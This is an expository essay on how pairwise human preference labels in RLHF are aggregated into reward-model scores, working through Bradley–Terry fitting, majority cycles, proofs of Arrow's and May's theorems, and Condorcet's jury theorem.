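# Pairwise comparison data, May's theorem and Arrow's three-alternative condition

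## How ratings of two responses become a score for every response

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. With only two options, a method can meet them all. Companies that train large language models also combine people's preferences, which they mostly collect by having a person read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then turns those picks into a score for every response the model might write. These scores can rank three or more responses, so Arrow's theorem can be relevant even though each pick compares only two.

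### Collecting the labels

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model until it can follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between responses and use them to fit a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers. Developers now also use other methods to finish a model, such as training on tasks with checkable answers like mathematics, but RLHF remains the main way human taste influences the model.

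The raters who compare responses for the best-known models are mostly professionals, though some products also ask ordinary users which of two answers they prefer. Raters often answer on a scale. A five-point scale lets them choose "A is much better", "A is better", "tie", "B is better" or "B is much better". An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so raters cannot declare a tie. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won.

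Some projects show raters more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI then split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine responses became 36 comparisons. Each comparison the reward model learns from has the same form as a label from a rater who saw only two responses, but pairs from one person's ranking can never contradict one another. A person who judges the same pairs separately might pick a over b, b over c and then c over a.

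In RLHF, each rater sees a small subset of the responses, and only a small subset of the raters sees any given response. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts this with elections, where theorists often assume that every voter ranks every candidate.

### The Bradley–Terry fit

To get from picks to scores, developers usually rely on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden strength, a positive number p, and the chance that a rater picks a over b is a's share of their combined strength, p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

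P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives two thirds, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

For each label, the loss that developers try to make small is

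loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 lower, so a confident wrong prediction raises the loss far more than a confident right one lowers it. Minimising the total loss over all labels means choosing the scores under which the observed labels were most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

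With a handful of responses, one could do this by hand, fitting a separate score for each. A reward model is instead a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Fitting it means adjusting the model's weights, which is why it can score responses that no rater has read. Dai and Fleisig treat the need to score new responses as a basic difference from voting, where winners are chosen from a fixed list of candidates.

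Developers then use the scores to train the language model. In the standard objective, described in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), they maximise the average score of the model's responses minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. If training reached the exact optimum, the odds of the model writing a rather than b would equal the starting odds multiplied by e^((r(a) − r(b))/β). Halpern and colleagues warn that small gaps in score can move a lot of probability. For example, if two raters in three prefer a to b, a leads by 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the odds in favour of a are multiplied by 1,024.

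*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that fits the same Bradley–Terry loss without a separate reward model. A response's implicit score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

### Three raters and a majority cycle

For example, a prompt asking for advice on sleeping better might get three responses. Response a is two plain sentences, b is a long plan with headings, and c is a warm reply that suggests seeing a doctor.

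In social choice theory, the raters are the voters and the three responses are the alternatives, which the collective output must rank even if no single rater sees them all. A profile lists every rater's preferences over the alternatives, and an aggregation rule turns each admissible profile into a collective ranking or choice. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls a rule that returns a complete ranking a social welfare function, and a rule that returns one winner a social choice function. A reward model is closer to a social welfare function, since anyone can sort the responses by score. Sorting by score always gives a transitive ranking, which means that if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c.

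Now let there be three raters, each with a perfectly sensible ranking.

| | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: a over b over c | a | b | a |
| Rater 2: b over c over a | b | b | c |
| Rater 3: c over a over b | a | c | c |
| Majority | a, 2 to 1 | b, 2 to 1 | c, 2 to 1 |

Most raters prefer the short answer to the long plan, most prefer the long plan to the warm reply, and most prefer the warm reply to the short answer, even though each rater's own preferences are consistent. This is called a majority cycle, or the Condorcet paradox.

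No three scores can agree with all three majorities. The first majority requires r(a) > r(b) and the second requires r(b) > r(c), which together imply r(a) > r(c), but the third requires r(c) > r(a). A Bradley–Terry fit always returns scores, even in this case, but they will fail to match at least one of the majorities.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) required only that the response a majority prefers get the higher score, without assuming any particular formula connecting scores to probabilities. They proved that, when no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. A cycle therefore rules out such scores whether the model uses Bradley–Terry's logistic curve or another one, and however large its neural network is. This result is narrower than Arrow's theorem because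 it concerns only scores that must match the majority on every pair, while Arrow's theorem also covers rules that never count pairwise majorities.

### When disagreement is noise

How much the cycle matters depends on why the raters disagree. A natural reading of the Bradley–Terry formula is that each response has one true score and the labels are noisy readings of it. The cycle above would then be an accident of a small sample. If the true scores rank a first, b second and c third, a has a better than even chance of beating c, and with enough labels the majorities will match that order. But if the three raters really do have different preferences, more labels will not help. Three thousand people who held the same three rankings in equal numbers would produce the same cycle, with every majority still two to one.

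*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes roughly this distinction between noise and disagreement. Noise is unwanted variation that hides the true label, such as variation from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines. Disagreement is signal when the task makes raters draw on their own beliefs and experience. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say it is reasonable to treat differences in ratings as noise when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that records those views without distortion. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad response plausibly meet these conditions. For example, choosing between two answers doesn't require a theory of voting when one of them gets a sum wrong.

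A good deal of real disagreement comes from differences in taste or interpretation. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). After excluding pairs on which every rater was indifferent or nearly so, the researchers found raters on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They traced over three quarters of these disagreements to things like length, complexity or a prompt that allowed two readings. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24% of the disagreements in the two datasets, respectively. The researchers assigned the causes by hand, with only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact shares deserve some caution. Even so, better instructions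 would not remove a rater's preference for short answers, because that preference is not a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset and found that the models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. This was true even when they trained the models on every rater's label, not just the majority's.

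Agreement rates alone cannot show whether raters disagree because of noise or because their values conflict. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and either cause could explain the rest. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers had no obvious conflict over values, shared an understanding of the task and tried to be consistent, yet they agreed on only about 60% of choices among four samples, where chance would give 25%. A single split vote is almost no evidence of either cause. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that a 2-to-1 result in its data on hateful posts may just mean that one person misread the post.

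A better test is to ask the same rater the same question twice. Random error should make a rater's answers vary, while a real conflict should leave each rater consistent but in disagreement with others. The test can still mislead if raters interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, and the remedy is to clarify the question rather than take a vote. They also describe people who answer without holding any preference, a pattern that survey researchers have known since the 1960s. When they dropped highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Arrow's theorem takes preferences as given, so it doesn't help with answers that don't reflect any. It is relevant when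 raters hold settled preferences, understand the question the same way and still want different things.

### The argument from pairs

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF directly and concluded that any voting rule which meets Arrow's other conditions must hand all the decisions to one individual. The obvious reply is that raters do not face Arrow's problem. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) set his theorem, for more than two alternatives, beside a theorem of Kenneth May's for exactly two, and the second is good news for majority voting. The reply goes like this:

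1. Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three alternatives to rank.
2. Each rating in the training data concerns exactly two responses.
3. For two alternatives, May's theorem picks out majority rule as the only rule that meets a few basic conditions of fairness.
4. Therefore Arrow's theorem does not bear on this training data.

Premises 1 and 3 are mathematics. Premise 2 is true of most current data, and of InstructGPT's data after OpenAI split the rankings into pairs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives some support to a milder form of the conclusion, calling Arrow-style results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF, though still useful as warnings. The weak point is the step from the premises to the conclusion, because premise 2 is about how many responses a rater sees, while premise 1 is about how many alternatives the output must rank.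 In the sleep example, raters need to see only two responses at a time, but the reward model has to put three in order.

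## Arrow's theorem and what the third alternative does in its proof

Arrow's theorem is about aggregation rules that return a ranking, for a fixed, finite group of raters and a fixed list of alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions on such a rule in what has become their standard form:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule returns an output for every possible profile. Three alternatives allow 13 rankings if ties count, so three raters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
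2. Ordering: the output is complete, meaning that for any two alternatives one is above the other or they tie, and it is transitive.
3. Weak Pareto: if every rater strictly prefers a to b, the output puts a above b.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every rater orders a and b the same way in two profiles, the output orders a and b the same way in both.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no rater whose strict preferences the output matches on every pair in every profile.

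According to Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and at least two raters. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) state both minimums in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. The theorem requires at least two raters because a lone rater is a dictator under weak Pareto.

*A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper that introduced the result, uses slightly different conditions. In place of weak Pareto, Arrow assumed that raising an alternative in the raters' rankings never takes away a collective win it had, and that the rule fixes no collective preference in advance. He derived weak Pareto from these two conditions and independence.

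### Two raters and a tie

Suppose there are two raters, and the rule follows them when they agree about a pair and declares a tie when they disagree. This works well for two alternatives, but adding a third causes problems.

With c added, suppose rater 1 ranks a over b over c, and rater 2 ranks c over a over b. Both prefer a to b, so the output puts a above b. They disagree about b and c and about a and c, so each of those pairs ties. But if a ties with c and c ties with b, transitivity requires a to tie with b, which contradicts the output putting a above b.

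Arrow's 1950 proof used this profile (Eichinger 2009, lecture slides on Arrow's paper, titled *“A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare” (1950)*). Arrow first proved that any rule for two raters that met his conditions must declare a tie whenever the two disagreed about a pair. He then needed only this profile to finish the proof.

### Power over one pair spreads to every pair

The general proof works with groups of raters. This version follows the textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result*, which stays close to Arrow's 1963 proof. A group G is decisive for a over b if the output puts a above b whenever everyone in G prefers a to b, whatever the other raters think. G is almost decisive for a over b if the output puts a above b whenever everyone in G prefers a to b and everyone outside G prefers b to a. Almost decisive is the weaker property because it covers only the case of total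 opposition.

Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions and G is almost decisive for a over b. Let c be a third alternative.

1. Let everyone in G rank a over b over c. Let everyone else put b above both a and c, and order a and c however they like. Unrestricted domain admits all these profiles. (Needs c.)
2. The output puts a above b, because G is almost decisive for a over b.
3. The output puts b above c by weak Pareto, because every rater prefers b to c. (Needs c.)
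4. The output puts a above c by transitivity. (Needs c.)
5. By independence, the collective order of a and c can depend only on how raters order a and c. Everyone in G prefers a to c, and the others could have held any view about those two. So G is decisive for a over c. (Needs c.)

G could initially decide one pair when everyone else had the opposite preference, and it can now decide a different pair whatever anyone else prefers. Repeating the argument with the alternatives relabeled shows that G decides every pair among the three. In each row below, one step follows from weak Pareto, another follows from the power G already has, and the two are combined by transitivity.

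| G is already almost decisive for | G ranks | Everyone else puts | G becomes decisive for |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | a, b, c | b above a and c | a over c |
| a over b | c, a, b | b and c above a | c over b |
| a over c | b, a, c | b and c above a | b over c |
| b over c | b, c, a | c above a and b | b over a |
| b over a | c, b, a | a and c above b | c over a |
| a over c | a, c, b | c above a and b | a over b |

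The last row returns to the pair that G started with, and even there the proof requires c to show that G is decisive, not just almost decisive.

With more than three alternatives, the same argument applies to one set of three after another. If u and v are two further alternatives, applying it to a, b and u shows that G is decisive for a over u, and applying it to a, u and v then shows that G is decisive for u over v. G is therefore decisive for every pair of alternatives.

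### The group shrinks to one person

It remains to show that some group with this power has only one member.

1. All the raters together are decisive for every pair, by weak Pareto.
2. So at least one group is almost decisive for some pair. The number of raters is finite, so there is a smallest such group. Call it G, and call its pair a over b.
3. Suppose G has two or more members. Let one of them rank a over b over c, let the rest of G rank c over a over b, and let everyone outside G rank b over c over a. (Needs c.)
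4. The output puts a above b, because all of G prefers a to b and everyone outside prefers b to a.
5. The output cannot put c above b. Only the rest of G prefers c to b, so by independence they would be almost decisive for c over b, and they are a smaller group than G. (Needs c.)
6. The output is complete, so b is at least level with c. Since a is above b, transitivity puts a above c. (Needs c.)
7. Only one person prefers a to c. By independence, that person alone is almost decisive for a over c, which again contradicts the choice of G as the smallest group. (Needs c.)

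So G has one member. The spreading argument shows that this person is decisive for every pair, and so is a dictator by definition. A rule that meets the first four conditions therefore breaks the fifth.

The rankings in line 3 are those of the three raters in the sleep example, which gives some intuition for why the decisive group keeps shrinking. Raters 1 and 3 form the majority for a over b, and raters 1 and 2 form the majority for b over c, so only rater 1 belongs to both. A transitive output would have to rank a over c, even though only rater 1 does. Majority rule never lets one rater override the other two, so it produces a cycle. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* proves that, under weak Pareto and independence, if two groups are decisive then their overlap is also decisive. In a finite group, taking such overlaps repeatedly leaves a single decisive person.

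### Arrow's conditions with two alternatives

If a and b are the only alternatives, every line marked "needs c" drops out of the proof. The remaining lines show only that some group is almost decisive for some pair. We cannot use them to extend that group's power or to reduce the group to a smaller one.

With only two alternatives, two of the five conditions also lose most or all of their force. Transitivity concerns chains such as a over b and b over c. Any chain of that length must repeat one of the two alternatives, so every complete output is transitive. Independence compares two profiles in which each rater orders a and b the same way. If a and b are the only alternatives, the two profiles are identical, so every rule satisfies independence.

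That leaves a rule with little to do. It must return something for every profile, follow a unanimous preference, and avoid having a dictator. With three raters, all of these rules pass:

- Majority rule, with a tie when the numbers are equal.
- Weighted majority, where for example one rater has three votes and the others have two each. Any two raters can outvote the third.
- "a unless everyone prefers b", which treats a as the default.
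- A two-thirds threshold, with a tie when neither response reaches it.
- Minority rule, which follows a unanimous group but otherwise puts the response with fewer supporters on top.

Minority rule satisfies all five conditions in their standard form, though nobody would choose it. (Arrow's 1950 list would have excluded it, because gaining a supporter can make a response lose.) With three raters, a wins under minority rule when one rater prefers it and the other two prefer b, so each rater is almost decisive for a over b. No rater is decisive, though, because a loses when exactly one other rater agrees. So with only two alternatives, a rater can be almost decisive without being decisive. The spreading argument in Arrow's proof uses a third alternative to show that an almost decisive rater must be decisive.

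If three raters rank two alternatives without ties, and the output may not tie them either, there are eight profiles and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Weak Pareto fixes the output for the two unanimous profiles, which leaves 64 rules. Three of these are dictatorships, one for each rater, and the other 61 meet all of Arrow's conditions.

With three raters and three alternatives, there are 6³ = 216 profiles of strict rankings and 6²¹⁶ possible rules, a number with 169 digits. *Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument* (Feys and Hansen, 2019) states the theorem for strict rankings: with at least three alternatives, the only rules that meet weak Pareto and independence are the dictatorships. There are exactly three of these, one for each rater. No non-dictatorial rule meets both conditions, whereas 61 do when the same raters rank only two alternatives.

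With two alternatives, Arrow's conditions allow collective decisions but don't determine how to make them. They support majority rule no more than minority rule, so any argument for majority rule in particular needs stronger conditions, such as those in May's theorem.

### A separate rule for each pair

A developer could try to use this freedom separately for each pair of responses. Each pair would be its own election, with its own labels and, if the developer liked, its own rule, such as a simple majority for one pair and extra weight for doctors on another. Taken alone, none of these elections has a third alternative.

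Arrow's independence condition already requires each pair to be settled by its own labels. Livson and Prokopenko define a rule as independent when it splits into separate functions, one for each pair, each using only the raters' preferences on that pair. Settling pairs separately therefore satisfies one of the theorem's conditions and gives no protection against the theorem. The problem arises when the separate results have to form a ranking.

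Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, proves a version of the theorem that fits this arrangement closely. Every rater has a strict ranking of a, b and c. A function f decides between a and b from the raters' answers to that question alone, g decides between b and c, and h decides between c and a. The three functions can be completely different from one another. Suppose that they never produce a cycle, whatever the raters' rankings are. Then there are only two possibilities:

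- One alternative always comes first, or always comes last, whatever the raters prefer. The function for the remaining pair can then be anything at all.
- All three functions depend on the same single rater. They copy that rater on every pair or reverse that rater on every pair.

Mossel doesn't assume weak Pareto. Adding it rules out the fixed alternatives and the reversed rater, leaving only the dictatorship. The first possibility allows freedom because once b is always last, only a and c remain to be ordered, and any function can order two alternatives without creating a cycle.

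In the main step of the proof, we write each rater's preferences as yes or no answers to three statements: a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a. Every combination of answers is a proper ranking except three yeses or three noes, which are cycles. Suppose that for some answers from the other raters, rater 1 can change the verdict on a and b by switching sides, and that for some answers from the other raters, rater 2 can change the verdict on b and c. We fix those answers.

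On the third statement, let rater 1 give the opposite of their own fixed answer about b and c, and let everyone else give the opposite of their own fixed answer about a and b. Every rater then has at least one yes and at least one no, and therefore a proper ranking, however raters 1 and 2 switch. These answers settle the collective verdict on c and a. Rater 1 can make the verdict on a and b match it, and rater 2 can make the verdict on b and c match it. The collective verdicts are then three yeses or three noes, which is a cycle.

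This matters for how companies collect labels, since different people usually label different pairs. If rater 1 alone compares a with b and picks a, rater 2 alone compares b with c and picks b, and rater 3 alone compares c with a and picks c, their verdicts form a cycle, even though each pick fits a sensible ranking and no two raters have contradicted each other about a pair. Replacing each rater with a panel that decides its pair by majority doesn't help, because the panels' verdicts can form the same cycle.

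Cycles can also involve more than three alternatives. Livson and Prokopenko prove that if a rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, then for some profile its output contains a cycle through every alternative. With ten responses, such a cycle would leave none of them in first or last place.

### Which rankings the raters must be able to hold

Arrow's theorem holds under a weaker condition than unrestricted domain. The proof used only a few profiles, each involving just three alternatives. Three alternatives are called a free triple if the raters might hold any combination of rankings of them. Independence means that the collective order of the triple depends only on how the raters rank its members. The theorem therefore applies to any free triple, and one rater dictates the order of those three alternatives, even if the raters' preferences over other alternatives are restricted.

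Arrow's original statement was too strong in implying that this rater must dictate everything. Eichinger describes a counterexample that Julian Blau published in 1957. There are four alternatives, and everyone puts d either above or below all of a, b and c. One person, called Glutton, puts d first whenever the others put it last, and last whenever they put it first. The rule follows Glutton on a, b and c, and follows the others on d. It meets all of Arrow's other conditions, and Glutton is not a dictator, because he always loses on d. Blau restored the theorem by requiring a wider range of preferences. But the counterexample would not reassure a developer much, because one person still fixes the order of three of the four alternatives.

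Some choices lack a free triple. If the alternatives are ways of dividing one pie and everyone cares only about the size of their own slice, each person's ranking is known in advance. But adding a second good can create a free triple. Arrow considered two selfish people sharing ten units of each of two goods. The first person could get 5 units of one good and 1 of the other, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, with the rest going to the second person. Switching from one of these divisions to another gives each person more of one good and less of the other. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't determine how either person ranks the three divisions, and every combination of rankings is possible.

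The sleep responses seem closer to the case of the two goods than to the case of the pie, since a sensible person could rank them in any order. Three answers to a sum that differed only in their number of mistakes would be closer to the pie, because all raters should rank them the same way.

### Comparing one profile with another

Independence is a condition on what a rule does across different profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by setting the profile behind the majority cycle next to a second one:

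| | First profile | Second profile | a or c, in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | a, b, c | b, a, c | a |
| Rater 2 | b, c, a | c, a, b | c |
| Rater 3 | c, a, b | b, c, a | c |

All three raters have moved b, but none has changed the order of a and c. A rule that satisfies independence must therefore give a and c the same collective order in both profiles. Majority rule does this, putting c above a each time. In the first profile, that order is part of a cycle, but in the second, majorities also prefer b to both a and c, so majority rule produces a consistent ranking of b, then c, then a.

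A set of labels comes from at most one of these profiles. Nobody can tell from the labels and final scores whether the rule satisfies independence, because that depends on what it would have returned if the raters had felt differently about b. Nor can anyone tell whether the rule is dictatorial. The encyclopedia quotes the economist Aanund Hylland, who pointed out that when only one profile is considered, a "dictator" may just be someone who happened to be on the winning side every time. Similarly, a rater whose picks all match a reward model's scores hasn't necessarily had any special influence on them.

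Arrow's theorem shows that any rule that meets the other four conditions will fail to give a ranking for at least one profile. The theorem therefore can't show that a particular dataset contains a cycle or that a particular ranking of responses is bad. It still matters to developers because they choose a rule before they know what the raters prefer, and then use it repeatedly.

The bad profiles may be too common to ignore. Feys and Hansen describe a quantitative version of the theorem, due to Gil Kalai, which shows that the more a rule avoids cycles, the more it resembles a dictatorship. But Kalai's result assumes a particular probability distribution over profiles. Real raters often agree about which response is better, so they may produce cycles much less often than that distribution would suggest.

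## May's theorem and what it establishes for two alternatives

For three raters and two responses, 61 rules meet all of Arrow's conditions and never declare a tie, so those conditions give no reason to choose majority rule over the other 60. Two years after Arrow's paper, the mathematician Kenneth May gave a reason in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) by proving that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that meets four conditions.

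Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the argument step by step. Each rater's opinion is 1 if they prefer a, −1 if they prefer b, and 0 if they are indifferent. A rule takes the full list of opinions and returns 1 if a wins, −1 if b wins, and 0 for a tie. May's conditions on the rule are:

1. Decisiveness: the rule returns exactly one of the three results for every possible list. A tie counts as a result.
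2. Anonymity: if the raters swap opinions among themselves, the result stays the same. May's own word for this was "egalitarian".
3. Neutrality: if every rater reverses their opinion, the result reverses too, and a tie stays a tie.
4. Positive responsiveness: if a is winning or tied, and one rater moves towards a while nobody else moves, then a wins. Together with neutrality, this gives b the same protection.

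Under simple majority rule, a wins if more raters prefer a than prefer b, b wins if more prefer b, and equal numbers produce a tie. Indifferent raters have no effect, so if two raters prefer a, one prefers b and 97 are indifferent, a wins. May's theorem is that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Any other rule sometimes fails to give a definite result, favours one rater or one response, or fails to respond to a change of mind.

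### The proof by counting

Majority rule meets the four conditions. To show that no other rule does, take any rule that meets them. By anonymity, its result depends only on how many raters prefer a, how many prefer b and how many are indifferent.

1. Suppose equal numbers prefer a and b, and the rule picks a. If every rater reverses their opinion, neutrality requires the rule to pick b. But the numbers on each side are the same as before, so anonymity requires it to pick a again. By decisiveness it can't do both. The same argument works if the rule starts by picking b, so equal numbers must produce a tie.
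2. Suppose a leads by one. If one of its supporters became indifferent, the numbers would be equal and the result would be a tie. When that rater moves back to a, positive responsiveness makes a the winner. If a leads by two, the same change of mind would leave it leading by one and winning, so a wins here too. Repeating this covers every larger lead.
3. Suppose b leads. If every rater reversed their opinion, a would lead and would win by step 2. By neutrality, b wins with the original opinions.

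We can see how much each condition excludes by counting the rules that remain. Three raters who must each prefer one of the two alternatives can produce eight profiles, and with three possible results for each profile there are 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. Under anonymity, only the number of raters who prefer a matters. That number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 rules. Under neutrality, the results for 3 and 2 determine the results for 0 and 1, which leaves nine rules. These nine include the minority rule that Arrow's conditions allowed, and a rule that declares a tie whatever the raters prefer. Positive responsiveness removes every rule except majority rule. If the raters may also be indifferent, there are 27 profiles and about 7.6 trillion rules, and majority rule is again the only one that meets all the conditions.

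### Dropping one condition at a time

May called his conditions independent, meaning that none of them follows from the other three. To prove this, one needs a rule for each condition that breaks that condition and keeps the rest. Hansen gives four such rules:

| Condition broken | Rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Majority rule, except that equal numbers make both a and b the winner | A 2-to-2 vote has two results |
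| Anonymity | Majority rule with rater 1's vote counted twice | Rater 1 can tie against two opponents, but rater 2 loses to two |
| Neutrality | a wins only with more than twice as many supporters as b | b wins a 3-to-2 vote whichever side has the three |
| Positive responsiveness | A response wins only if everyone prefers it, and otherwise there is a tie | A 2-to-2 vote stays a tie when it becomes 3 to 1 |

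In 1953 May published a further note on what he called the complete independence of the conditions.

A two-thirds threshold breaks neutrality if b wins by default when neither response reaches the threshold. If the result is a tie instead, the rule is neutral but breaks positive responsiveness. With ten raters, for example, a 5-to-5 vote is a tie, and it remains a tie when one rater changes sides and makes it 6 to 4. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* mentions the version with ties as one of many rules other than majority rule that satisfy anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition.

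The case for majority rule over such thresholds therefore depends on requiring that a single change of mind break a tie. A weaker condition would require only that extra support never hurts a response. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* states that, under this weaker condition, if raters must pick a side, the rule must set a quota above half the raters and declare a tie whenever neither response reaches it. With ten raters, the quota can be anything from 6 to 11. A quota of 6 is majority rule, and a quota of 11 always produces a tie because it can't be reached.

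### When a developer might want to break a condition

In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006), Goodin and List defend May's conditions for ordinary elections, where nobody has a good reason to treat voters or options differently. They add that some of the conditions may need relaxing for expert panels and for decisions that favour the status quo. Training data can come from expert panels and can also favour the status quo.

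Giving experts' votes more weight violates anonymity, but it can make the result more accurate. Suppose a prompt asks about a drug dose, and a pharmacist picks the better response 90% of the time while two other raters each do so 60% of the time, all independently. A majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, because the other two can outvote the pharmacist, so the developer would do better to follow the pharmacist alone.

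Unequal weights violate anonymity only if they change the result for some profile, though. If nobody abstains, weights of three, two and two give the same result as majority rule for every profile, so the rule satisfies anonymity.

A standing preference for refusing dangerous requests breaks neutrality. Suppose a prompt asks how to make a nerve agent, one response refuses, and the other gives instructions. If three of five raters prefer the instructions, majority rule labels them the better response. A developer could require more than two thirds of the votes before the instructions win, or could let the refusal win regardless of the votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares one-sided thresholds like the two-thirds rule to the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. Always letting the refusal win also breaks weak Pareto, because the refusal would win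 even if every rater preferred the instructions. That seems like the right result for a nerve agent, which is a reason to doubt that a fair vote among raters should settle every label.

The developer could instead write guidelines that tell raters to prefer refusals, and then count votes by majority. This rule is neutral, because neutrality concerns only how a rule treats the votes it receives, and the preference for refusals would be in the votes. Neutrality is still desirable for differences that shouldn't matter, such as which response appears on the left of the screen.

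A developer may want to violate positive responsiveness if raters make mistakes. A 6-to-4 vote could easily have gone the other way with a different ten raters, and treating it as a tie avoids training the model on a difference that may not exist. Decisiveness also has a practical drawback, because it requires a result even for a pair that confused every rater. A developer who discards such pairs is using a rule that gives no result for some profiles, which violates decisiveness.

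### Strength of preference and the choice of raters

The voting rule in May's theorem takes only 1, 0 or −1 from each person, so it can't account for how strongly anyone feels. Suppose two raters slightly prefer the short answer about sleep and a third strongly prefers the long plan. If we could measure the strength of these preferences, we might find 1 unit for each of the first two raters and 3 for the third. Majority rule would pick the short answer, satisfying 2 units of preference instead of 3.

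According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority rule gives the largest total satisfaction if everyone has the same amount at stake. If stakes differ, the largest total comes from weighting each vote in proportion to that person's stake, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010. Such weights break anonymity for a reason unrelated to expertise.

Keeping raters' scores for how strongly they prefer an option would help only if the scores meant the same thing from different people, but one rater may click "much better" where another with the same feelings clicks "better". Arrow thought that comparing satisfaction between people had no meaning. That seems too strong to me as a description of everyday life, where people constantly make such comparisons, but a five-point scale is weak evidence for them.

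May's theorem also takes the group of raters as given. Anonymity requires equal treatment of the people who vote, but it doesn't restrict who can vote. A developer who hires only pharmacists to rate medical answers can satisfy anonymity by giving each of them one vote, even though patients have none. Choosing the raters can therefore have the same effect as giving some people a weight of zero, without breaking any of May's conditions. If a company's raters mostly come from one country or profession, majority rule will return that group's preferences.

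The theorem also does not cover a third response. May suggested that one could build choices among more than two alternatives from the pairwise results, but Arrow objected that this works only if those results are transitive.

### Whether the majority is right

May's theorem justifies majority rule by how the rule treats raters and responses, without assuming that either response is really better. A much older argument, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, justifies majority rule by its chance of finding the correct answer. In *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, List calls the first kind of argument procedural and the second epistemic.

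The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states Condorcet's result in modern form. The theorem assumes that one of two alternatives is correct regardless of the vote, and that each person independently has the same chance, greater than one half, of choosing it. Under these assumptions, the chance that a majority is right increases with the size of the group, counting only odd sizes, and approaches 1.

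For example, if three raters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation gives 68.3% for five raters and about 98% for 101.

If raters judge independently and each is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority label less accurate. A majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. This could happen on prompts where the wrong response sounds more convincing than the right one.

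Independence is harder to satisfy than it looks, because raters who work alone can still make the same mistakes. They read the same responses, follow the same guidelines and share many assumptions. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on 80% of prompts, but only 20% of the time on the other 20%, which are misleading. Each rater is right 60% of the time overall, but the raters' errors tend to fall on the same prompts.

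| Number of raters | Majority right if every prompt is equally hard | Majority right if a fifth of prompts are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

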